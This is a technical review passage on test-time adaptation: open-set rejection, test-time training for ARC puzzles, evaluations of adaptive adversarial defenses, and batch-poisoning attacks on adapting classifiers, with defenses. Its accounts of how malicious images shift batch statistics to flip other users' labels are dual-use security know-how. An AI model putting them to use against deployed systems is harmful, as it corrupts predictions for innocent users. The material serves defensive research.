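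The trade-off is worse when the system has to reject images, because any threshold also rejects some known images that the system would have labeled correctly. Li and Shelhamer chose the entropy threshold that gave the best average of accuracy on known images and rejection of unknown ones. With this threshold, UniEnt rejected 89.5% of the house numbers but labeled only 65.2% of the known images correctly, about 19 points fewer than without rejection. Tent rejected 59.8% of the house numbers and labeled 70.2% of the known images correctly. When thresholds were chosen only for accuracy on known images, the methods rejected almost no unknown ones.

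The researchers also tested how well each method's filter detects images from unknown classes. UniEnt's filter rejected 77.0% of the house numbers and SoTTA's rejected 68.0%, but OSTTA's rejected only 52.6%, barely better than chance. If OSTTA's filter improves accuracy, it probably does so by excluding known images that the model has mislabeled.

On ImageNet-C, the methods that raised accuracy still failed to detect unknown classes reliably. The unknown images came from ImageNet-O, which shows objects outside ImageNet's classes, and a ResNet-50 ran through all 15 corruptions without a reset. OSTTA raised accuracy from the fixed classifier's 18.2% to 38.3%, but its detection score was 43.0%, compared with 43.5% for the fixed classifier. Scores below 50% mean that the model tended to be more confident about unknown objects than known ones. UniEnt reached 35.5% accuracy and 50.1% detection,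 which is no better than guessing. Tent's accuracy fell to 5.6%, but unknown images were not the main cause, since its accuracy was only 9.6% without them.

The ranking also depended on the shift. When Li and Shelhamer paired ImageNet-O with artistic versions of ImageNet's classes, SoTTA had the best detection score (78.0%) and UniEnt had one of the worst (39.2%).

Adaptation became less effective as the share of unknown images in each batch rose from 25% to 75%. OSTTA's accuracy on known images fell from 40.1% to 35.0%, and SAR's fell from 29.6% to 18.4%. In Li and Shelhamer's results, UniEnt's detection score rose from 47.2% to 53.6%, although they write that every detection measure got worse.

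In another test, entire batches of unknown images arrived between batches of known ones. The loss fell by an average of 0.018 on unknown images and 0.0035 on known ones, so the model was becoming more confident about objects outside its known classes. These averages are small compared with the variation between measurements.

### Letting every class score low

Softmax contributes to the problem because it depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −2, −2.5 and −3 give the tram sign the same probabilities as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li and Shelhamer propose replacing it with a sigmoid, which gives each class a separate probability:

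p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_k))

With scores of −2, −2.5 and −3, these probabilities are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, so the classifier can indicate that the sign fits none of its classes. The engineer has to retrain the final layer on labeled source data before deployment.

This change raised Tent's detection score from 70.0% to 83.0% when the unknown images were house numbers, and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The fixed classifier with sigmoid outputs scored 80.6%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on adaptation. Sigmoid outputs also didn't make Tent stable on a long stream. On ImageNet-C, Tent with sigmoid outputs reached 7.0% accuracy, less than half of its own source model's 15.1%.

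### Learning a rule from a few demonstrations

A system that rejects the tram sign still needs labeled examples before it can name the sign. It would also need them to learn a new task, such as sorting signs the freight company's way. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests how well a system can learn a new rule from very few examples.

An ARC puzzle usually shows two to four pairs of colored grids. One rule turns every input grid into its output, for example by reflecting a shape or letting colored cells fall to the bottom. The solver has to produce the output for a new input. It may submit two answers, and succeeds only if every cell of one answer is correct. The original version, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles.

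Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied test-time training to these puzzles. The original method needed a self-supervised task because its images had no labels. Here the demonstrations include their answers, so the system can train on the real task. The researchers first trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on synthetic puzzles. For each new puzzle, the system does the following:

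1. Hide one demonstration's output and keep the other demonstrations as examples. Three demonstrations make three small practice puzzles.
2. Make more practice puzzles by reordering the examples, rotating or reflecting the grids, and swapping colors, up to a limit of 250.
3. Train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to predict the outputs.
4. Solve several transformed versions of the real puzzle, reverse the transformations, and take a vote.
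5. Discard the adapter before the next puzzle.

The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter's rank (the width of B) is 64, the system trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Without updates, the model solved 18.3% of the 400 evaluation puzzles. With test-time training it solved 47.1%, but some of that gain came from the vote, which requires no learning. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports the two effects separately for another ARC system. Voting over transformed versions multiplied accuracy on private puzzles by 2.6, and fine-tuning on each puzzle multiplied it by a further 3.

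Akyürek and colleagues tested changes to the method on 80 puzzles with a smaller model. The model solved 38% fewer puzzles when they trained it directly on the demonstrations, without hiding one at a time, and 55% fewer when they omitted the rotations and other transformations. It solved 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter, perhaps because the puzzles look alike but follow conflicting rules.

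### ARC as a vision problem

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) used an image model instead of a language model. The model, VARC, is a vision transformer with only 18 million parameters. It places each grid on a larger canvas, at varying positions and sizes, and classifies the color of every output cell. It also takes a task embedding, a list of 512 numbers that identifies the puzzle.

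VARC first trains on the 400 training puzzles and about 400,000 extra examples. For a new puzzle, it starts with a random task embedding and makes 50 altered versions of the puzzle. It then trains both the embedding and the network on all 51 versions for 100 rounds, which takes about 70 seconds on one GPU. To answer, it runs ordinary feed-forward passes on 510 views of the new input and chooses the output by vote.

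VARC solved 54.5% of the evaluation puzzles. An ensemble of two networks, with four training runs each, solved 60.4%, about the same as the average person (60.2%). With no training before it received a new puzzle, VARC still solved 26.4%. Training on each puzzle separately gave a score about 10 points higher than training on all the evaluation puzzles together. As with Akyürek and colleagues' adapters, it helped to discard what the system had learned from other puzzles.

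Hu and colleagues don't report a score for VARC without updates, and a random embedding would give the network no information about the new rule. The nearest comparison is *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026), in which Deliège, Beger and colleagues froze the network and trained only the embedding. ConceptARC and Mini-ARC are two other sets of grid puzzles.

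| What the system trains on each puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ConceptARC | Mini-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task embedding only | 17.2% | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| Embedding and network together | 53.8% | 32.5% | 62.4% |
| Embedding first, then network | 55.2% | 37.5% | 71.1% |

Training only the embedding, which makes up less than 0.01% of the model's weights, solved about a third as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as training all the weights. The frozen network could probably already apply the rules for those puzzles, so the embedding only had to select the right one.

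Deliège and colleagues found limits to this approach in a simpler test, using puzzles in which a single colored cell moves by up to five squares horizontally and vertically. Training only the embedding solved 19.8% of the puzzles, while training the network solved them all. They also trained a network on some of these moves and tested it on others. Training the embedding worked for many moves that lay between those in the training set, but not for longer moves. Updating the network's weights therefore seems to matter most when the new rule isn't a combination of rules the network has already learned.

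More training on each puzzle also helped. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) trained VARC and another small model, TRM, on either about 15,000 or 300,000 examples per puzzle. The larger amount gave a higher score in all 20 comparisons, with a median gain of about 6 points for VARC and 5 for TRM, but VARC's time per puzzle rose from about two minutes to half an hour. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the consistent direction of the results is more reliable than the size of any one gain.

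### What language models' scores do and don't show

On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, VARC scored 8.3% and its ensemble 11.1%. A system built on the large language model Grok-4 scored 29.4% on a leaderboard that Hu and colleagues consulted in November 2025. Training a small vision model on each puzzle was therefore not the most accurate approach even then, but researchers still use it. *LoopSight* (2026), for example, describes a vision model that updates all its parameters on each puzzle's demonstrations.

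The language models' higher scores are not evidence in favor of fixed weights unless the weights are known to stay fixed during a test. Deliège and colleagues say that the best ARC performers are closed models whose internal representations outsiders can't extract. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues report whether such models' weights change for each puzzle, and this can't be inferred from a score. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck add that the training data are also unknown, which makes it hard to tell whether a language model worked out a rule during the test or had seen similar puzzles before.

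### Learning within a forward pass

In-context learning puts demonstrations of the new task in the prompt and doesn't change the weights, so information about the task exists only in the model's activations.

A small calculation shows how a forward pass could do the work of a gradient step. Suppose a linear model predicts y as w·x, starts with w = 0, and takes one step on the squared loss ½ Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)². The new weights are w = η Σ_i y_i x_i, so the prediction for a new input x is

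w·x = η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

The right-hand side sums the examples' labels, weighting each by how similar its example is to the new input. A simplified version of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines parts of its input, can calculate this sum without storing w. For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.2. The gradient step gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6 for x = 3. The attention formula gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6.

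This proves only that a forward pass can carry out a step of learning. Akyürek and colleagues cite evidence that in-context learning in real language models doesn't always behave like standard learning algorithms and often struggles with unfamiliar tasks.

They also measured how much weight updates add to it. BIG-Bench Hard contains 27 kinds of language and reasoning problem. A language model with 8 billion parameters averaged 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt, and 57.8% when it also trained on practice tasks made from those ten examples. This comparison isolates the effect of training better than the one on ARC, because the system didn't use voting. Training raised accuracy by at least two points on 12 kinds of problem and lowered it by at least that much on two others, including true-or-false logic expressions, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

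Fast-weight layers build the update into the network itself. The layer contains a matrix W that changes as the network reads its input. The network's other weights stay fixed after training, and turn each part of the input into a key k, a value v and a query q. The layer tries to make W recall the value from the key, by taking a gradient step on ½‖Wk − v‖²:

W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

The layer then outputs Wq. If k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.5, W goes from 0 to 1 after one step and to 1.5 after a second step on the same pair, so the value the layer recalls for k gets closer to 2. If W starts at zero and the layer computes every error from that starting value, the output is η Σ_i v_i (k_i·q). This is the attention formula again, with values in place of labels, so the same calculation can count as either a weight update or an ordinary forward pass.

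These designs make learning harder to distinguish from feed-forward classification. Niu and colleagues include even hidden states among the things that test-time learning may change. For an engineer, how long a change lasts matters more than whether it is stored in a weight.

Suppose the freight company's system has the same six labeled signs in its prompt for every photograph. It can follow the company's rule, but a mistake on one photograph can't affect the next, and engineers can validate the model and the prompt together. If the system starts adding its own recent labels to the prompt, it becomes an adapting system, and one mislabeled sign can lead to more errors. Similarly, a fast-weight layer's update is episodic if W restarts with each photograph and continual if W carries over to the next.

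## Adversarial inputs and poisoned streams

The errors described in the previous sections were mostly accidental, but an attacker can also cause errors deliberately, for example by altering an image so that the model mislabels it. Updating the model during use could help it resist such images, but it also allows *poisoning*, in which the attacker's inputs change the model so that it mislabels other people's inputs.

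### Defenses that optimize at test time

Researchers usually limit an attacker to changing each pixel value by at most ε. An altered image x + δ fools the model if

argmax_k f_k(x + δ) ≠ y, where |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f_k is the score for class k and y is the correct label. For small images, a common limit is ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack. Because nobody can try every possible alteration, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

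The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images with their correct labels and then freezes it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines nine defenses that instead run an iterative calculation on each input. The paper distinguishes input purification, which changes the image to remove the attacker's alteration before passing it to a fixed model, from model adaptation, which changes the model's weights, statistics or activations.

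The researchers assumed that the attacker knew how the defense worked and had access to the model. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 for seven of the nine defenses. The first adapts the model, and the other six purify the input.

| Defense | Claimed | Measured | Fixed model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
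| Purify by weakening unstable labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Purify with a detector of altered images | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purify by contrastive learning | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Purify by raising confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purify until altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purify with a denoising model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

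None of the nine defenses significantly improved on fixed defenses, and the first four in the table made their underlying models less robust. The denoising defense helped an unprotected model, but adversarially trained models in the same table scored 49% to 67% without it. The two defenses not shown each added about five points to models that had almost no robustness.

With 1,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a measured loss of one or two points is weak evidence that a defense reduces robustness. It is still good evidence against a claimed gain of several points.

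### Why iterative defenses are easy to overrate

The defense that raises confidence changes the image so that the model becomes more confident in its current label. This is much like entropy minimization, applied to the image instead of the weights. Since the label stays the same, an image that fools the fixed model still fools the defended one, so a test that shows the defense improving robustness is misleading.

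Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change to the input. With two classes, if the correct one leads by a score of s, the gradient of the loss with respect to s has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.12 at s = 2 but about 0.000000002 at s = 20. A defense that raises the model's confidence therefore leaves these attacks almost no gradient to follow, without moving the boundary between the classes. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the model's labels, robust accuracy fell to 66.6% both with and without the defense.

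The defense that scored 3.7% changes each image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies. It tries 11 purification strengths with five steps each, so it takes 518 times as long as the fixed model. Its designers had measured 51.0% using images altered in a single step to fool the fixed model. An attack that took the purification steps into account almost completely defeated it. In the original tests, single-step attacks often did better than attacks with many steps, which was a warning sign because attacks with more steps should be able to search more thoroughly.

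Long calculations may also have gradients that vanish, explode or do not exist, and random steps can change the answer from one run to the next. The delay discourages thorough testing. If each prediction takes 518 times as long as the fixed model's, an attack that needs 1,000 predictions takes as long as 518,000 predictions by the fixed model.

AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, can inflate the results because by default it returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. If researchers generate images against a robust fixed model and then test them on the defended version, many of those images are unaltered. This made the defense with the stable layer appear to have a robust accuracy of 60.9%, but its accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues altered every image.

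The recommended evaluation starts with images altered to fool the fixed model, including those that failed to fool it. It then uses attacks that need only output labels or scores, and finally an attack designed for the complete defense. If that last attack is weaker than a general one, the evaluation is probably faulty.

### Recent defenses for CLIP

Fixed CLIP has almost no resistance to adversarial images, so even a weak defense can appear to help a lot. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which it describes as the first test-time defense for CLIP. TTC alters the image again to move its features away from their starting point. Because nobody needs to look at the result, TTC can change pixels more than an attacker who wants to avoid notice can. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, separates defenses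 that update the model during testing from those that, like TTC, leave its parameters unchanged.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight test-time defenses, including its own, BaP. Some of the results were:

| System | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed CLIP | 68.1% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| TTE (averages over altered copies) | 71.5% | 32.4% | 92.3% | 47.0% |
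| TTC | 54.7% | 35.8% | 94.1% | 18.4% |
| Anti-Adv (raises confidence) | 68.0% | 37.1% | 89.3% | 78.5% |
| R-TPT (prompt tuning) | 71.2% | 60.0% | 90.2% | 82.1% |
| BaP | 65.9% | 60.7% | 93.2% | 53.7% |

R-TPT, a robust version of test-time prompt tuning, did nearly as well as BaP on attacked ImageNet images and much better on attacked CIFAR-10 images. It also beat TTE on both, so tuning the prompt may improve on averaging over altered copies alone.

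The Anti-Adv score is a reason for caution. Anti-Adv appears to be the confidence-raising defense that Croce and colleagues found to have no effect, yet here it seems to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 1.1% to 78.5%. Either this version changes many of CLIP's predicted labels, or the attack failed because it had too little gradient to follow. An attack that uses only predicted labels could help distinguish these explanations.

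How much these defenses help also depends on what the attacker knows. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports raising CLIP's average robust accuracy by 52.4 points while lowering ordinary accuracy by only 1.1 points, but it assumes that attackers know the model's weights and don't know that a defense is in use. The attack could also change pixel values by only 1/255, an eighth of the limit in the CIFAR-10 tests by Croce and colleagues. *ATAC* (2025) uses a better test of its own defense, with two attacks built against it using full knowledge of its settings. It also tests TTC against an attack designed to defeat TTC. Until other defenses face similar tests, their high scores are evidence of protection only against attackers who don't know about them.

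### How one input affects another

A fixed classifier calculates its prediction for image x_i as f(x_i; θ₀), where θ₀ is the source model. Other people's images don't appear in the formula, so they can't affect the answer. An adapting system that learns from a batch calculates

f(x_i; θ(x_1, …, x_n))

When a model adapts to a batch of images at test time, every image in the batch can affect every prediction. Suppose many drivers send photographs of signs to a single server, which processes them in batches. An attacker who sends some of the photographs may be able to change the labels other drivers receive without altering their photographs.

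An attacker can do this by shifting the batch's normalization statistics. Suppose four ordinary signs produce activations of 2, 3, 3 and 4 in one channel. Their mean is 3, and the activation of 4 normalizes to about 1.4. If a malicious image in the same batch produces an activation of 28, the mean rises to 8 and the standard deviation to about 10. The activation of 4 then normalizes to −0.4, so later layers receive a different value for the same photograph.

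Attackers can also exploit shared weights. If malicious images contribute to a gradient step, the new weights may serve the attacker's purpose. If the system keeps its updates, the damage can also affect people whose photographs arrive in later batches.

### The 2023 attacks

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the danger with batches of 200 moderately corrupted images. In each trial, they chose one ordinary image and a random wrong label, then tried to make the system assign that label to the image by changing only other images in the batch. The table shows how often they succeeded.

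| Dataset | Malicious images out of 200 | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

The attacks in the table exploited only the shared statistics, so a system can be vulnerable even if it never takes a gradient step. Malicious images can also lower overall accuracy on ordinary images. With 20 malicious images per batch on ImageNet-C, the error rate on ordinary images rose from 47.8% to 79.0% with new statistics, and from 45.5% to 75.0% with Tent.

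Malicious images can look harmless. In batches of foggy photographs, 20 images with artificial fog designed for the attack changed the model's label for the target image in 84% of trials with new statistics and 76% with Tent. An attacker can also limit the damage to other predictions to avoid notice. On CIFAR-10-C, one version of the attack lowered accuracy on the other, ordinary images by only about 2 points and still succeeded in more than 75% of trials.

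These results depend on an attacker who knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. A malicious employee might have this access, but an ordinary user of the server wouldn't.

Wu and colleagues also tested defenses. An adversarially trained source model reduced the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when the batch contained eight malicious images, but the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time with 32 malicious images. Another defense blends the saved and new statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did for small batches. With a weight of 0.6 on the saved statistics, the malicious image in the earlier example raises the mean by 2 instead of 5. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell only when this weight exceeded 0.6. Using only saved statistics in the last few layers helped further. Together, the two changes lowered the success rate for an ordinary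 source model by about 50 points with almost no loss of accuracy, though adding more malicious images could still overcome them.

### Attackers with less access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier studies exaggerated the risk. They assume an attacker who knows the source model but not its current weights, can't see other people's images, and has to send malicious inputs while the system is in use. The attacker can still learn something about the current model from its answers to those inputs.

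The table gives error rates on other people's images at severity 5. "Worst attack" is the highest error rate from any attack the researchers tried with malicious batches spread evenly through the stream.

| System | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 43.8% | 43.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
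| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. That is reasonable for CoTTA, but under attack Tent still did far worse than the fixed classifier on CIFAR-10-C. EATA's error rate on the same dataset rose from 18.0% to 45.2%, slightly above the fixed classifier's. On ImageNet-C, even poisoned Tent had a lower error rate than the fixed classifier. If the fixed classifier performs badly enough, an attack can therefore cause serious damage without removing the whole benefit of adaptation.

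To find out which safeguards mattered, researchers added them one at a time to plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C. They used two kinds of poison: images the model is uncertain about, and images it confidently mislabels. Filtering out high-entropy images reduced the error from 73.9% to 35.9% with uncertain poison, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% with confident poison. Requiring consistent predictions on altered copies reduced both error rates to between 20% and 24%. Averaging the weights over time reduced them to about 20%, close to the rate without an attack.

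Averaging slows every update, including malicious ones. But CoTTA, which relies on averaging, collapsed on CCC even without an attacker, so a safeguard that works in a short poisoning test may fail over months of use.

More recent work examines less visible attacks. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies attackers who want to change particular predictions without being detected. It points out that these two goals can require opposite updates to the model, which may limit what such an attacker can achieve.

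### Medians and pooled predictions

*MedBN* (2024) makes normalization less sensitive to extreme inputs by using medians. In the earlier example, the malicious image raises the mean of the activations from 3 to 8, but the median stays at 3. Engineers can combine MedBN with most methods that adapt batch normalization layers, and in the paper's experiments, adding it to SoTTA gave the best robustness on all benchmarks. It doesn't work in networks without batch normalization, and a median offers little protection once malicious images make up half the batch.

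SAFER takes a different approach. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, designed it to work with existing methods such as Tent:

1. Make four randomly altered copies of each image, always including some blurring or another filter that removes fine detail.
2. Run the original and the copies through the network, and measure how closely the features of each version match those of the others across the batch.
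3. Discard the version that matches least well.
4. Average the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that match better.
5. Output this average, and use it in place of the ordinary prediction when updating the model.

For example, if the original scores 0.2 and the copies score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, SAFER discards the original and weights the copies 0.20, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.30. The idea is that blurring weakens the attacker's alteration in every copy, so an altered original should stand out.

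The researchers used a separate model to alter images before placing them in the stream. The table shows average accuracy over the four styles in PACS when none, half or all of the images were altered. Unlike Su and colleagues' error rates, these figures include the altered images.

| System | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 80.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Fixed, adversarially trained | 58.1% | 58.0% | 57.8% |
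| Tent | 85.3% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Tent was more accurate than the fixed classifier on ordinary images but less accurate under attack. Most of its drop in accuracy probably came from misclassifying the altered images rather than from their effect on predictions for other images. If half the images had been altered and had affected only their own predictions, Tent's accuracy should have been about 56.6%, midway between 85.3% and 27.8%, and it was only 3.5 points lower. This also makes the comparison unfair to MedBN, which protects predictions for ordinary images from malicious ones but doesn't repair altered images.

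Compressing every image as a JPEG gave more than 90% of SAFER's improvement over Tent under full attack, with much less computation. Averaging predictions over altered copies of each image accounts for only part of SAFER's gain. Near the end of a fully attacked stream of art images, Tent with SAFER was about 75% accurate, compared with about 47% for a fixed model that used the same kind of averaging.

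SAFER needs about five times as much computation as Tent because it processes five versions of each image. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. On Office-Home's art images, for example, it lowered Tent's accuracy from 56.4% to 51.2%.

SAFER's most serious weakness appeared when Koziak and Guo tested an attack designed for it. On the art images, accuracy fell from about 80% to 6–7%, only slightly better than Tent without SAFER. They acknowledge that SAFER protects only against images prepared with another model. This repeats the pattern in the 2022 evaluation, except that SAFER's designers found the weakness themselves.

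### Limiting exposure

The surest way to stop one person's inputs from affecting another's is to adapt to each image separately and then restore the source model. Wu and colleagues left such methods out of their poisoning study because each prediction is independent of other inputs. Restoring the model after each batch isn't enough if the batch contains several people's images, because an attack can do all its damage within one batch. Adapting to single images is slower and less accurate, since most of the gain from test-time training on rotation came from keeping the updates.

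A server can instead keep separate weights and statistics for each user, and never mix users in a batch. This takes little storage if only the normalization layers change. A ResNet-50 has about 53,000 scales and shifts, which occupy about 0.2 MB per user. The larger drawback is that the model has only one user's data to adapt to. ETA needed thousands of images to reach its highest accuracy, so someone who sends 50 photographs would get little of the benefit.

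State that is kept separate also has to stay out of any shared model. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on federated systems, in which many devices contribute to a shared model while adapting it to their own users. Even if each car keeps its updates to itself, someone who alters several signs along a road might still affect how a passing car reads the next one.

Scheduled resets limit how long poisoned weights remain in use. With RDumb's interval, they could still remain for 1,000 batches, and the attacker can start again after each reset. More frequent resets limit the damage further but leave less time to learn from ordinary inputs. Restoring randomly chosen weights gives partial protection. In tests by Su and colleagues, it reduced the error caused by uncertain poison from 73.9% to 50.7%, but it added nothing once the other three safeguards were in place.

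Limiting how many images one user can contribute to a batch also helps, but the limit may have to be very low. Five images out of 200 were enough to change the target's label in about three-quarters of the ImageNet-C trials with Tent. A strict limit can delay large legitimate requests, and an attacker with many accounts can avoid it.

Monitoring is less dependable against attacks than against natural shifts such as fog. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm responds to a rise in average error, so it could miss an attack that changes one label and lowers overall accuracy by 2 points. Its guarantee against false alarms also assumes that inputs are independent, and an attacker can violate that assumption by choosing each image in response to the model's earlier answers.

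For the labels that matter most, an engineer can run the unchanged source model alongside the adapting system and use the source model's answer when the two disagree. Other people's inputs can't change that answer. This requires one more forward pass per image and loses every correction that adaptation would have made to those labels.
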